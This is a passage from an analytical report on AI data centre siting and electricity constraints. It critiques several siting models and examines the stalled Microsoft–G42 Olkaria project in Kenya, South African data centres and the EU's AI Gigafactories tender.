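This formula can produce negative probabilities, which are meaningless, because S runs from −1 to +1. Suppose three regions are equally relevant and have tone scores of 0.8, 0.5 and −0.4. The formula gives them probabilities of 89%, 56% and −44%. The software may correct for this, but the published method doesn't explain how. Positive language in a press release is also weak evidence that a company will build, since companies have reasons to sound enthusiastic while they negotiate with several governments.

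The language model has less influence on the results than the description suggests. Chen and colleagues project that the six companies' electricity use will grow from 118 TWh in 2024 to between 239 and 295 TWh in 2030. They assume that demand from existing sites grows 10% a year, which alone gives 209 TWh by 2030, or 71–87% of the total. They divide this 209 TWh among regions by counting each company's existing sites, regardless of size. The 2030 stress map therefore mostly reflects where the companies had sites in 2024.

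A comparison with the IEA's forecast offers little extra support. Chen and colleagues assume that very large data centres use 70% of all data centre electricity and that the six companies account for 40% of this. Applying these shares to the IEA's earlier figure of 945 TWh gives 265 TWh, which is within the paper's range. But both shares are assumptions, and the comparison covers only the world total, not the predicted locations. A better test would be to give the language model only documents from before 2020 and compare its predictions with the sites that companies have built since.

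Reported waits for a grid connection give a partial test of the index. They are consistent with it in Northern Virginia, where waits are up to seven years and the state's projected index is 0.20 to 0.30, and in Texas, where the index is low and projects connect quickly. Japan is an exception, since it scores below 0.10 but data centres around Tokyo wait more than five years. Chen and colleagues also name the Netherlands as a centre of European growth, although waits there reach ten years and, according to *From Grid to Chip* (2026), Amsterdam has paused new projects for lack of grid capacity.

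The index misses these cases because it leaves out transmission. If Arvela, the hypothetical country with full power lines and an eight-year wait, generated 100 TWh a year and its data centres used 5 TWh, its index would be a low 0.05 despite the wait. The index can also overstate stress in a place that imports electricity easily, such as Virginia, which shares a grid with all or part of twelve other states.

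The index also doesn't identify good places to build. A country with no data centres scores zero even if it has almost no electricity, so South Sudan could look less stressed than Texas. High scores don't deter companies in the projection either. Ireland has already had to pause new data centres, but in the projection demand there can keep growing however little supply is left. The index is a useful warning that data centres may come to dominate some small electricity systems, but it is poor evidence about why companies choose one place over another.

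### Where data centres would go if cost and resources decided

Qu and colleagues start from the fact that data travels more easily than electricity. The World Bank likewise describes computing as highly tradable across borders. Their model takes the new capacity that the IEA expects by 2030 and looks for the locations that minimise:

Total cost = yearly construction and running costs + penalty × capacity still without power in 2030

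Qu and colleagues used a model that estimates construction costs in more than 4,000 regions and represents the power systems of 149 countries. Each site in the model can use the grid or generate its own power, within limits on electricity, water, land and fibre connections. They ran it for four IEA scenarios of data centre growth combined with nine climate policies.

If countries only expanded power supply near existing data centres, 10–15% of the world's data centre capacity would still be waiting for a connection in 2030. Moving capacity abroad would bring more than 95% of this delayed capacity online. Nearly 90% of the capacity that moves comes from the United States and Europe. In the slowest-growth scenario, Canada takes 47% of the relocated capacity, helped by hydroelectric power, a cold climate and cheap land, and Norway takes 18%. In the fastest-growth scenario, the best sites fill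 up, Canada's share falls to 29%, and more of Europe's capacity goes to the Middle East. Latin America also gains, but sub-Saharan Africa isn't among the main destinations.

In the slow-growth scenario, relocation cuts average construction costs by 46% compared with generating power locally, from $17.70 to $9.60 per watt. For a 100 MW site, the saving is about $810 million. These costs exclude chips and servers. If roughly $2 billion of computer equipment is added to both totals, the saving is only about 21% of the total cost.

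Few places are too far from users to host a data centre. Qu and colleagues allow 100 milliseconds of latency for most services, of which 5 milliseconds is processing. Each kilometre adds 0.012 milliseconds to the round trip, including detours in the cable route, so a data centre can be about 7,900 kilometres from its users. Lagos is about 5,000 kilometres from London, well within that limit. Halving the permitted latency to 50 milliseconds leaves only about 3% more of the delayed capacity unconnected.

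Qu and colleagues model reliability as a cost. They convert national figures for the length and frequency of outages (SAIDI and SAIFI) into the backup equipment a site would need. In North America this adds $0.43 per watt, or $43 million for a 100 MW site. Treating outages as an expense rather than a bar to building is sensible, because backup power costs little compared with the revenue it protects. But where regional outage data are missing, they estimate outages from regional GDP, which assumes that richer regions have more reliable power. The results for those regions therefore can't show whether reliability matters separately from income.

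The model also includes individual power lines for only 24 countries and treats every other country as a single point with no internal bottlenecks. South Africa is the only sub-Saharan country among the 24. Canada and the Gulf states aren't on the published list, which suggests that the model sets no limits on moving electricity within several of the most popular destinations. Canada's large share may therefore be partly a product of the method.

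Qu and colleagues' model mostly leaves out politics. They acknowledge that it omits energy security and data security, and that large-scale relocation would require governments to remove barriers to data flows. The model also omits American controls on chip exports and sets no limit on the capacity of undersea cables. Their map is best read as an estimate of where resources would allow data centres to be built rather than a forecast.

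### What the models disagree about

The models answer different questions, which accounts for some of their disagreements.

| | Phillips-Robins and colleagues | Chen and colleagues | Qu and colleagues |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Purpose | Value one site for its owner | Predict six companies' demand by region | Minimise costs and unconnected capacity worldwide |
| Cost of chips | Included | Not modelled | Excluded |
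| Wait for power | Postpones income | Not modelled | Penalty if unconnected in 2030 |
| Outages | Not compared | Not modelled | Add backup costs |
| Cost of capital | 6% everywhere | Not modelled | Varies by country |
| Places that do well | UAE, United States, Finland, Canada | Texas, Japan, Australia | Canada, Nordic countries, Arabian Peninsula |

The United States is near the top of the Carnegie ranking but is the largest source of relocated capacity in Qu and colleagues' model. These results are compatible because the Carnegie estimate assumes a favourable place such as Texas, while Qu and colleagues move capacity out of areas that can't connect it by 2030. The sources disagree more directly about the Gulf. Qu and colleagues attribute its appeal partly to energy, whereas GovAI finds that energy is cheaper in the United States and suggests that subsidies, business opportunities or a wish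 to hedge against American delays may explain companies' interest.

Differences in the cost of capital matter most for poor countries, and only Qu and colleagues include them. They test two kinds of financing, one at local rates and one at an international rate plus a premium for country risk. They then exclude places where capital would cost more than the project is likely to earn, mainly in parts of North Africa, southern Latin America, West Asia and Eastern Europe. To spread construction costs over a site's life of N years at a cost of capital r, they multiply them by:

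r(1 + r)^N ÷ ((1 + r)^N − 1)

These models leave out chips, so they understate how much expensive capital adds to the cost of an AI data centre. Suppose a 100 MW site needs $900 million for buildings and electrical equipment that last 20 years, and $2 billion for computer equipment that lasts four. Raising the cost of capital from 6% to 12% adds about $42 million a year for the buildings and electrical equipment and $81 million for the computer equipment, or $123 million in total. At the American price of 7.5 cents per kWh in the Carnegie model, the site's electricity bill is about $66 million a year. The site would therefore cost more in a country where investors demand 12% than in one where they accept 6%, even if electricity in the first country were free.

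## Reports on projects where power is scarce: Kenya and South Africa

The siting models provide little information about poor countries, so reports on individual projects are the best available evidence for them. The best-known African case is a Microsoft data centre in Kenya. The country's president blames the project's failure to start on a lack of electricity, while people familiar with the negotiations blame a disagreement about money.

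### The plan for Olkaria

Olkaria is a geothermal field about 100 kilometres northwest of Nairobi, where power stations use underground steam to drive turbines. Geothermal plants run day and night in any weather, which suits a data centre. EcoCloud, a local developer, broke ground there in 2023 on a data centre with a 24 MW first phase, according to Data Center Dynamics' *Microsoft and G42 to build geothermal powered data center in Kenya*. In March 2024, EcoCloud and G42, an AI company from Abu Dhabi, announced a larger campus that would start at 100 MW and could grow to 1 GW.

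Microsoft joined in May 2024, during President William Ruto's state visit to Washington. Microsoft's *Accelerating AI opportunity and climate solutions in Africa* (2024) describes a campus that would run entirely on geothermal energy and host a new East African region of Azure, Microsoft's cloud service. According to Site Selection's *Digital giants unveil billion dollar data and skills plan*, the campus would open 24 months after the partners signed definitive agreements. According to Techpoint Africa's *Kenya gets $1 billion from Microsoft and UAE’s G42* (2024), they were about to sign only a letter of intent, and G42 was to lead the effort to secure an initial $1 billion for several projects, including the campus.

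That sum was far too small for a gigawatt of AI computing. Epoch AI estimates that AI data centres cost $29 billion per gigawatt, chips included. At that rate, $1 billion pays for about 34 MW. Ordinary cloud servers cost less per megawatt, so the money might have covered most of a 100 MW first phase, but the full gigawatt was a long-term goal with no budget.

Semafor's *Energy shortfall ‘problem’ scuppers Kenya’s $1B Microsoft data center* (2026) gives the fullest account of what happened next. According to officials who spoke anonymously, Kenya's technology ministry sent the National Treasury a concept note in 2025 to secure funding for the project, but the Treasury did not approve it. By August 2025, when Kenyan officials met Microsoft executives, it was clear that the site would not open in May 2026 as planned. A month later, the developers still had not broken ground.

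In a speech to Kenyans in Doha that November, Ruto blamed a shortage of electricity. *Kenya's $1B Microsoft data centre project in limbo over power concerns* (Kimani, 2026) reports him saying that one data centre needed 1,000 MW and the whole country had 2,300 MW. In Nairobi around the end of April 2026, he said that to switch the site on "we would need to shut off power for half the country". In September 2026, iAfrica still called the project Microsoft's "most stalled African project" in the headline of *Microsoft Names Angela Nganga East Africa Lead* (2026).

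### How much of Kenya's power the site would need

News reports put Kenya's installed capacity at either about 3,000 MW or 3,840 MW. The higher figure, used in Global Finance's *Kenya’s Power Grid Limits Tech Growth*, includes plants that can't supply the public grid. For June 2025, Kenya Engineer's *Energy & Petroleum Statistics Report 2025* lists 3,192 MW on the grid, 604 MW that businesses had built for their own use, and 45 MW in remote areas off the grid.

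The newest detailed figures come from the country's energy regulator, in EPRA's *Biannual Energy & Petroleum Statistics Report Financial Year 2025/2026* (2026). In December 2025 Kenya had 3,869 MW in all, of which 3,193 MW was on the grid, including 200 MW of imports. The grid plants and imports could actually deliver 3,082 MW. Peak demand has since reached a record 2,549 MW, on 15 July 2026, according to Capital FM's *Kenya* (2026). (Kimani puts the 2025 peak above 3,000 MW, which conflicts with the regulator's data.)

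The table compares both sizes of the campus with these figures. The average supply comes from the regulator's data for the year to June 2026, reported in allAfrica's *Kenya* (2026).

| Measure | Total | 100 MW first phase | 1 GW full size |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All installed capacity | 3,869 MW | 2.6% | 26% |
| Grid-connected capacity | 3,193 MW | 3.1% | 31% |
| Record peak demand | 2,549 MW | 3.9% | 39% |
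| Average supply over the year | 1,792 MW | 5.6% | 56% |
| Geothermal plants' effective capacity | 876 MW | 11% | 114% |

Ruto's "half the country" is therefore about right for the full one-gigawatt campus, if it means half the electricity Kenya uses in a year, but it overstates the first phase's demand tenfold. Kenya's geothermal plants combined could not have supplied the full campus. Site Selection mentions 10 GW of Kenyan geothermal energy, but that must be the estimated resource underground.

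The grid has the least spare power between seven and nine in the evening, when demand peaks and solar panels produce nothing. The next table shows how much power would be spare at the record peak under three conditions, based on capacity in December 2025.

| Supply available at the evening peak | No data centre | With 100 MW | With 1 GW |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Everything, 3,082 MW | 533 MW spare | 433 MW spare | 467 MW short |
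| No solar, 2,872 MW | 323 MW spare | 223 MW spare | 677 MW short |
| No solar or wind, 2,446 MW | 103 MW short | 203 MW short | 1,103 MW short |

On a windless evening, a gigawatt campus would force cuts equal to 43% of existing demand, which again is close to Ruto's description. The first phase would double a shortage that Kenya would already have. These figures ignore breakdowns, low water behind dams and full power lines, which would worsen the shortage, and some new geothermal capacity that opened at Menengai in 2026, which would reduce it. Ruto said in Doha that Kenya was already rationing power daily between five and ten in the evening. Business Daily's *Electricity curtailment dips to second-lowest level in 5 years* (2026) links to an August 2026 report that the country's reserve had shrunk to 3.3%. If that is a share of peak demand, it is about 84 MW, less than the first phase would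 use.

Late at night, however, Kenya has had more power than it needs. Demand is low between midnight and five, so the grid operator orders geothermal plants to cut their output, a practice called curtailment. In the second half of 2024, shortly after Microsoft's announcement, Kenya curtailed 512 GWh of geothermal and wind power, an average of 556 MW if all of it fell in those five hours. The promise of abundant geothermal power was therefore reasonable for part of the day. A year later this average had fallen to 267 MW, and in December 2025 to 99 MW, because demand at night had risen from 1,152 MW to over 1,400 MW.

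A data centre that runs around the clock needs spare power in the evening too, and could store some in batteries. To stay off the grid from 5 to 10 p.m., a 100 MW site would need 500 MWh of storage. At an assumed $200 per kilowatt-hour, that would cost $100 million, or about 3% of the price of an AI data centre of that size. Recharging the batteries between midnight and 5 a.m. would raise the site's draw to 200 MW in those hours. The surplus would easily have covered this in July 2025, when curtailment averaged 411 MW, but only half of it by December.

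Outages were a smaller obstacle than the evening shortage. In the second half of 2025, an average Kenyan customer lost power 3.5 times a month, for 8.4 hours in total. The regulator's target was 1.5 hours. Macharia reports in *Kenya Power reliability slips as outage duration rises to three hours* that outages became longer and more frequent over the year to June 2026. But 8.4 hours a month is about 1.1% of the time, and generators could cover that at little cost compared with a data centre's revenue. A site beside the Olkaria power stations would also avoid many faults on local lines.

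### The disagreement over guaranteed payments

Bloomberg Law's *Microsoft’s African Data Center Falters on Payment Demands* (2026) gives a different reason for the delay. Microsoft and G42 asked Kenya's government to commit to paying for a certain amount of the site's capacity every year, according to people familiar with the private talks. The talks broke down because the government couldn't offer guarantees at the level Microsoft wanted. The companies might eventually build something smaller.

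Nobody has published the sum Microsoft asked for, but a rough calculation suggests its scale. Recovering $1 billion over ten years with a 12% return for investors takes about $177 million a year, before running costs. A guarantee covering half of this would cost Kenya nearly $90 million a year if nobody used the capacity. Semafor cites a forecast that Kenya's data centre market will triple to $805 million by 2031, which puts it at about $270 million now. If these figures measure yearly spending, the new site would have needed a very large share of the market to pay for itself.

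The Next Web's *Microsoft-G42 Kenya data centre stalls over government offtake demands* argues that Kenyan businesses alone would not buy enough cloud services to justify the site, and that Kenya's strained public finances ruled out a multi-year commitment. It cites no source for either claim, though both are plausible. It also points out that hyperscalers don't usually ask governments for such commitments.

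The government denies that the project is dead. Tom's Hardware reports in *Microsoft's massive Kenya AI data center* that John Tanui, the senior official at the information ministry, told Bloomberg that the companies had not withdrawn and that talks were continuing. He added that the scale of the site "still requires some structuring". Philip Thigo, Kenya's technology envoy, said that Ruto had only meant to show how much energy such projects need. Global Finance nevertheless calls it abandoned. The project is probably best described as stalled, since nobody has cancelled it or reported any construction.

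All these accounts come from people with an interest in the outcome. Semafor notes that Ruto used the story to promote a $38 billion infrastructure programme, with an election due in 2027. A power shortage is also easier to admit than a Treasury refusal. Bloomberg's sources are anonymous and may have wanted to put pressure on one side. The announcement was partly diplomatic, since Washington wanted to counter Chinese influence in East Africa and Microsoft had just invested $1.5 billion in G42, which had agreed to give up its Chinese holdings.

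The payment dispute explains the stalled first phase better than the power shortage does. By the time Ruto spoke in Doha, the project had missed its schedule and the Treasury had withheld approval. A guarantee of yearly payments would presumably have needed the Treasury's consent, so Semafor and Bloomberg may be describing the same refusal. Ordinary customers also raised Kenya's peak demand by 110 MW between December 2025 and July 2026, more than the first phase would have added.

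Microsoft is investing $190 billion in 2026 and adds about a gigawatt of data centre capacity every three months, according to Tom's Hardware. At those rates, it spends $1 billion in two days and adds 100 MW in about nine days. A company of that size doesn't need Kenya's help to pay for a building, but it would ask for a guarantee if it doubted that enough customers would come.

Power still mattered for later phases. Ruto wants 10,000 MW of capacity by 2030, which means adding about 6,800 MW to the grid in four years, but Kenya commissioned no new grid power stations in the second half of 2025. A company hoping to expand from 100 MW to a gigawatt would have had good reason to doubt that it could get enough electricity, and that doubt may have made the first phase less attractive.

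### Other projects in Kenya

Several other companies are pursuing data centres in Kenya, which suggests that the country has at least some power for them. Nxtra, a subsidiary of the phone company Airtel Africa, began building a 44 MW data centre in Tatu City, near Nairobi, in September 2025 and planned to finish it in 2026. It would use power equal to 1.7% of Kenya's peak demand. EcoCloud is still discussing a 60 MW project with the government.

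Oracle is taking a cheaper route that lets it use a local company's building and power connection. In January 2026 it chose iXAfrica to host a Nairobi cloud region. The region had not opened by 13 November, when Tanui met an Oracle executive to discuss progress, according to Telecompaper's *Oracle discusses Nairobi Region progress with Kenyan government* (2026).

These projects show that a national power shortage still leaves room for sites of a few tens of megawatts. They don't show why Olkaria stalled, because a smaller site needs both less power and fewer customers. *Africa's AI Future Hinges On Smaller, Local Data Centres* (allAfrica, 2026), a report on the views of African experts, favours building at this scale.

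A proposal for the port city of Mombasa could test more clearly whether grid power or payment was the main obstacle at Olkaria. *Greek Firm Proposes $1.5bn Off-Grid AI Data Centre in Mombasa* (Whitehead, 2026) reports that Amaco, a Greek energy group, wants to build a $1.5 billion AI data centre there that would not use the national grid. If Amaco finds customers and builds it without a state guarantee, that would suggest grid power was the main obstacle. If it secures power but still can't raise the money, the payment explanation would look stronger.

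Amaco's Kenyan data centre is still only a plan. Wanzala, in *Greek's Amaco partners with US firm for planned Kenya data centre*, reports that the turbine maker GE Vernova will support it. The article describes the $1.5 billion as the price of a "smart power system", so it is unclear how much of the money would go on computing. If the design relies on large gas turbines, Amaco may have to join GE Vernova's long waiting list.

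Microsoft is also reducing its presence in Kenya in ways that have little to do with electricity. In October 2026 it told staff at its Nairobi development centre that it was closing the engineering operations there, according to *Microsoft’s Nairobi Africa Development Centre Reportedly Closing Its Engineering Operations* (Whitehead, 2026). An office of software engineers needs very little power, and the closure could be part of wider cost-cutting, so it is weak evidence about Olkaria. But it will leave Nairobi with fewer jobs for experienced engineers, whatever happens to the grid.

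### South Africa

South Africa has a much larger electricity system than Kenya, with peak demand of roughly 30 GW, but for years it could not meet that demand. Eskom, the state utility, prevented a general collapse by load-shedding, or cutting off different areas in turn. Each "stage" removes about 1,000 MW of demand. Microsoft opened its first South African cloud regions in 2019, during a period of frequent load-shedding. It still has none elsewhere in Africa, despite Kenya's attractive geothermal supply. This suggests that customers matter more than reliable power, at least for cloud services.

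Supply has improved since then. Awonusi (2026) notes in *The grid inside the grid* that Eskom's outlook for the winter of 2026 projected no load-shedding. The main difficulty now is moving electricity to where customers want it, because the country needs more and stronger transmission lines. Baker McKenzie, a law firm that advises on energy projects, adds that lenders worry about limited grid access and lines too full to carry a power station's output.

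Large companies in South Africa increasingly buy their own renewable power through "wheeling". A solar farm feeds electricity into the national grid in one province, and a customer elsewhere takes the same amount out and pays a fee for using the lines. Teraco, a big data centre operator, is building a 120 MW solar plant in the Free State for its sites in Johannesburg and Cape Town. These contracts depend on cooperation from Eskom and the local council, and practice differs from place to place.

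A data centre that relies on wheeling still depends on the public grid. If Teraco's solar plant in the Free State produces a quarter of its maximum output on average, it would supply about 30 MW. Baker McKenzie puts the IT load of South Africa's largest data centre operator at nearly 190 MW in early 2026. A plant of this size would cover at most a sixth of that load on average, and none of it at night. The rest has to come from other generators over the same lines.

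Announced projects could push South Africa's data centre IT load past 1,200 MW, according to Baker McKenzie. That is roughly the amount cut in one stage of load-shedding and about 4% of peak demand, before cooling, which is manageable if the lines can carry it. But the same article forecasts that the whole of Africa will have only about 1,200 MW by 2030. Either the forecast for Africa is too low, or developers will build only part of what they have announced in South Africa, which seems more likely given what happened at Olkaria.

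Baker McKenzie also says that power now constrains new data centres more than capital or chips do. It later cites a view from the World Economic Forum and the Africa Data Centres Association that the real constraint is a combination of GPU costs, power costs and uncertain demand, made worse by overpriced capital. The evidence from Kenya fits this second view better.

Microsoft's latest investment is a modest $329 million for South Africa, announced in April 2026, to cover land for later growth, power and water supplies, more capacity in its existing regions, and training in AI skills. Spent entirely on AI data centres, that would buy about 11 MW at Epoch AI's price per megawatt. According to The Next Web, the investment is partly a hedge against delays in Kenya, and private customers in South Africa already provide the demand that Microsoft wanted Kenya's government to guarantee.

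Cassava Technologies, a pan-African internet and data centre company, has built its plans around AI from the start. In March 2026 it announced the launch of a South African "AI factory", Nvidia's term for a data centre designed for AI work. A year earlier it planned to start with about 3,000 Nvidia GPUs there. At 1,700 watts each, the figure for an H100 with all overheads, these would draw around 5 MW. That is far below 1% of South Africa's peak demand and a two-hundredth of the load of the largest American site. Almost any big city can supply this much electricity, so for now the price of chips and the number of paying customers are much more likely than power to limit Cassava's growth.

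### Who gains and who loses from a large new load

Critics fear that data centres will take electricity that homes and other businesses need. Awonusi argues that data centres can create a "grid inside the grid", a reliable private supply within a public system that still has difficulty connecting new power stations. Data centres in Africa may not benefit the people who live around them. In May 2026, community groups in Cape Town challenged two data centres planned by the American company Equinix, which could together need 160 MW. The groups complained that the applications gave too little information about electricity, water, emissions and backup power.

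Households can also lose money even if their power supply is unaffected. *The Global AI Buildout Needs Energy Transition Guardrails*, from the American environmental group NRDC, warns that utilities may spread the cost of new lines and power stations over all their customers. If the expected data centres are then not built, the public pays for equipment that nobody uses. Kenya avoided a version of this risk at Olkaria when it declined to guarantee payments for cloud capacity.

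Supporters see data centres as "anchor customers". A power station is expensive to build and takes many years to pay off, so lenders want to know someone will buy its output. Baker McKenzie argues that AI data centres are large, may sign long contracts and will probably pay extra for reliability, which makes new generation easier to finance. With enough batteries, data centres could also draw less power from the grid when it is under strain. NRDC accepts that large digital loads could help pay for clean energy and better grids, provided the new generation is additional.

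The anchor argument should suit Kenya particularly well. Geothermal plants cost a lot to build and little to run, and they earn nothing for the output they have to cut at night. A steady 100 MW customer would buy 876 GWh a year, about 14% of what Kenya's geothermal plants generated in the year to June 2026. But an anchor customer guarantees income for the power station, whereas Microsoft reportedly wanted the government to guarantee income for the data centre. Without a separate contract to pay for new wells, the data centre would have competed with existing customers for the output of existing plants. In the second half of 2025, Kenya met rising demand partly by burning 24% more fuel in its oil-fired stations and importing 25% more electricity, so the data centre, though described as geothermal, would probably have increased both in the short run.

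The effect on household electrification is less direct than critics often suggest. About 23% of Kenyans, roughly 13 million people, lack electricity. If they live in households of five, giving each household a Tier 3 supply of 1,000 watt-hours a day would take an average of about 108 MW, ignoring losses. The first phase at Olkaria would have used nearly that much. A Tier 1 supply for the same households would take only 1.3 MW.

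Cancelling a data centre doesn't connect those homes, though, because a shortage of generation isn't the main reason they lack electricity. Kenya connected 182,195 new customers in the second half of 2025, down from 194,654 a year earlier, even though there was no data centre at Olkaria. A data centre competes more immediately with people who already have electricity. If Kenya is rationing power in the evening, every megawatt a data centre uses then lengthens other customers' blackouts.

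Private power supply also long predates AI and extends well beyond it. Kenyan businesses had 677 MW of their own generating capacity by June 2026, 73 MW more than a year earlier, according to Business Daily's *Businesses add 72,800 kW of solar power for own use* (2026). They wanted lower bills and steadier power. This relieves the public grid at midday, but firms that buy less from the grid also pay less towards its upkeep, which can raise prices for everyone else. An off-grid data centre in Mombasa would neither worsen nor ease the evening shortage.

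Awonusi's proposed conditions deal with most of these objections. Governments would publish the power, water, land, tax and guarantee terms of each large project, check that new contracts add generation, and require developers to invest in the shared grid and give local users access to the computing. But a government competing with its neighbours for a single large investor may have little bargaining power to insist on any of these conditions.

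### What these sites can do

Most of the capacity planned in Kenya and South Africa is for cloud services (data storage, web hosting and business software). The most likely AI use is inference. Baker McKenzie reports that many African companies now run their AI work abroad or in South African cloud regions because local chips are scarce and expensive. Nearby sites would reduce delays and keep sensitive data in the country. Cheap, reliable power probably would not make local AI services much cheaper, though the firm expects it to. In the Carnegie model, electricity costs less than 5% of an American AI data centre's revenue, so halving the price of electricity would let the centre cut its own prices by only about 2.5%.

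The sites could also train models, and some have more than enough power for serious training. The figures in the table are worked out as if each operator filled its entire site with H100s, at 1,700 watts each, and used them all for a single run of 10^26 calculations, about the size of a recent frontier run.

| Site | Power | H100s | Length of the run | Cost at $29 billion per GW |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
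| Cassava's first 3,000 GPUs | 5 MW | 3,000 | Nearly 3 years | $0.15 billion |
| Nxtra, Tatu City | 44 MW | 26,000 | 4 months | $1.3 billion |
| Olkaria, first phase | 100 MW | 59,000 | 7 weeks | $2.9 billion |
| Equinix, two sites in Cape Town | 160 MW | 94,000 | 1 month | $4.6 billion |

None of the operators plans to do this. They will rent space and servers to many customers, and much of the equipment won't be GPUs. But a run of this size would need less than 2% of Kenya's peak demand, and Nxtra began arranging its power supply during the shortage that Ruto described. Kenya lacks a company willing to spend over a billion dollars on one training cluster there. Its grid could not supply the very largest runs at the evening peak, since the growth forecast by EPRI and Epoch AI implies that they will draw 400 to 700 MW by late 2026.

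Cassava's cluster is better suited to smaller jobs. Developers could use it to adapt existing models to African languages, train small models from scratch, or serve models to local users. It would have enough power to repeat the training of DeepSeek-V3, which took around 3 MW, but the customer would need enough money to rent most of the cluster for months and engineers as skilled as DeepSeek's. Testing other companies' models needs even less power, and Kenya already takes part in international model testing without a large AI data centre of its own.

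## Reports on projects where grids are congested: the European Union, India and Malaysia

Nearly every home in the European Union, India and Malaysia has electricity, so household access can't explain why these places have so much less AI computing than the United States. The European Union had under 5% of the world's high-performance AI computing in 2025, according to Phillips-Robins and colleagues. Amazon's campus at New Carlisle, Indiana, appears to have more computing power than all the major AI data centres reported in Europe combined.

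Reports on new projects often give one capacity figure without specifying what it covers. Announced capacity is what a company or government says it intends to build. Contracted capacity is backed by a signed agreement, either with a customer for the computing or with a utility for the power. Operating capacity is already running.

### The EU's AI Gigafactories programme

The European Union's main attempt to catch up is its AI Gigafactories programme, which would support up to seven large AI data centres. Private consortia would build and run them, and the EU and its member states would buy part of the computing. In June 2025, companies submitted 76 non-binding expressions of interest for 60 sites in 16 member states, according to the European Commission's *Overwhelming response as 76 respondents express interest in the European AI Gigafactories* (2025).

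OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, received its first Nvidia chips in the same month. Phillips-Robins and colleagues estimate that by December 2025 it was running about 100,000 GB200s, with more than 200 MW of computing. The EU had not yet opened its tender, and by June 2026 nobody had started building a gigafactory.

| Date | Step |
| --- | --- |
| 20 June 2025 | Call for expressions of interest closes |
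| 16 January 2026 | EU adopts the legal basis for funding |
| 30 July 2026 | Tender opens, with a deadline of 12 November |
| October 2026 | Deadline moves to 3 December |
| 5 November 2026 | Deadline for medium-sized projects moves to 4 February 2027 |

The tender opened more than 13 months after the expressions of interest closed. EuroHPC JU, the EU body that runs Europe's shared supercomputers, announced it in *The EuroHPC Joint Undertaking launches the AI Gigafactories Call* (2026). Economía Digital's *Europa amplía el plazo para las gigafactorías de IA* (2026) reports that no bids had arrived before the October extension. That is weak evidence of a lack of interest, since the original deadline was still three weeks away and bidders for large public contracts often submit in the last few days.

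In May 2026, Creative Collaboration's *French companies bid $10bn* (2026) relayed a Bloomberg report that a group called AION had bid to build a 200 MW gigafactory in France. Scaleway, the cloud subsidiary of the French telecoms company Iliad, leads the group. The tender would not open for more than two months, so AION's 200 MW was announced capacity without a contract.

### The size of a gigafactory

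The tender has one lot for medium-sized gigafactories and another for large ones. The table gives the minimum sizes and the EU's maximum payments per project, as listed in EuroHPC JU's *Tender Specifications* (2026). Chip counts are in H100-equivalents.

| | Lot 1, medium | Lot 2, large |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Number of projects | 4 | 3 |
| Chips at opening | 25,000 | 40,000 |
| Chips after expansion | 75,000 | 100,000 |
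| Power at opening | 15–30 MW | 20–50 MW |
| Power after expansion | 120 MW | 150 MW |
| EU payments, first phase | €100 million | €200 million |
| EU payments, both phases | Up to €500 million | Up to €1 billion |

Europe's most powerful AI supercomputer, JUPITER in Germany, has about 24,000 H100-equivalents. A medium-sized gigafactory could therefore open with hardly more computing power than JUPITER. If all seven gigafactories opened at their minimum sizes, they would have 220,000 H100-equivalents together. Abilene probably had more than that by December 2025, because each of its GB200s is about two and a half times as fast as an H100.

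After expansion, the seven gigafactories would together have at least 600,000 H100-equivalents and 930 MW, a little less power than New Carlisle already has. The EU has not yet secured money for the expansion. Stan (2026), in *Europe opens bidding for seven AI ‘gigafactories’*, writes that each would house at least 100,000 chips, but the specifications require that many only at the three large ones, and only after expansion.

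A gigafactory could still train a serious model. A consortium that used 40,000 H100s for nothing else could complete a run of 10^26 calculations in about ten weeks. But frontier runs are growing quickly. Euronews' *EU opens call for seven 'gigafactories' to train AI technologies* (2026) gives mid-2028 as the target for opening, and EPRI and Epoch AI forecast that the largest training run that year will draw 1 to 2 GW. A new gigafactory with 15 to 50 MW would have at most 5% of that power.

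### Delay from procurement and finance

EuroHPC JU's *Call for tenders for the selection of Artificial Intelligence Gigafactory Consortia* (2026) says the latest extension is meant to give member states time to complete their national budgets and commit funds. The EU requires states to contribute at least as much as it does. EuroHPC JU's *FAQs AI Gigafactories* says that states with unfinished 2026 budgets can make provisional promises but should make firm ones six weeks before tenders close. Under the original deadline, states had until 1 October to do so. If the six-week rule still applies, the new Lot 1 deadline gives them until 24 December, when most governments have settled the next year's budgets.

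EAIF (2026), a European AI industry group, warned in a March letter that the timetable would be difficult for countries that had already set their budgets for the year.

The private share is much larger and probably harder to raise. The EU expects each gigafactory to cost at least €4–5 billion. It will pay up to 17% of the cost of the computing equipment, and member states must at least match this. The supercomputing specialist Lockwood notes that the consortium must pay the other 66% and all the running costs. Public payments start only when the site opens and run for five years. For the first phase of a medium-sized gigafactory, the minimum public contribution is €200 million, or €40 million a year.

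Microsoft and G42 reportedly wanted a similar promise from Kenya. So far, €1 billion of EU money is firm. Another €4 billion depends on the EU's budget after 2027, according to *The shaky sovereignty bet behind the EU’s AI Gigafactories* (2026) by Open Future, a European think tank.

Even with this guarantee, a gigafactory may not find enough customers. Kyriasoglou, Volpicelli and Hernanz Lizarraga reported for Bloomberg in June 2026 that unclear demand and uncertainty about when subsidies would arrive threatened the plan. *The AI Gigafactory*, in Internet Policy Review, describes a roundtable in Amsterdam at which four experts agreed that the programme had no clearly justified business case.

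### How the grid affects the programme

None of the official reasons for delay involves electricity, and at least one bidder seems to have enough of it. The Portugal Brief's *Portugal Has Until 12 November to File Its Sines Bid* (2026) describes a site on the Portuguese coast with undersea cables, a deep-water port and power. The head of the Luso-German Chamber of Commerce said German investors were worried about bureaucracy. This is one small outlet's account of a bid that Portugal was promoting, but it fits the wider evidence that procurement and finance caused the delays up to November 2026.

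Grid congestion may have a less visible effect by determining which of the 60 proposed sites can compete. A consortium must open the first phase within 18 months of signing its contract. The usual wait for power in Germany or Spain is much longer, so a consortium there would need a site that is already connected or its own power generation. An unsuitable site may never enter the tender, so nobody would record its absence as a delay.

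The expansion is more demanding because a consortium has 12 months to reach 120 or 150 MW once the EU releases money for it. The consortium therefore has to secure most of its power before it knows whether the second phase will happen. A grid operator with a long queue may be unwilling to hold 100 MW for a project without funding, and the consortium may not want to pay to reserve it.

The specifications treat chips more strictly than power. A consortium that doesn't commit to enough chips is ineligible, whereas power capacity affects its proposal's score. The consortium can also argue that it needs less power than the stated minimum. This flexibility allows for efficient new chips, but the EU could also choose a project whose power supply later proves inadequate.

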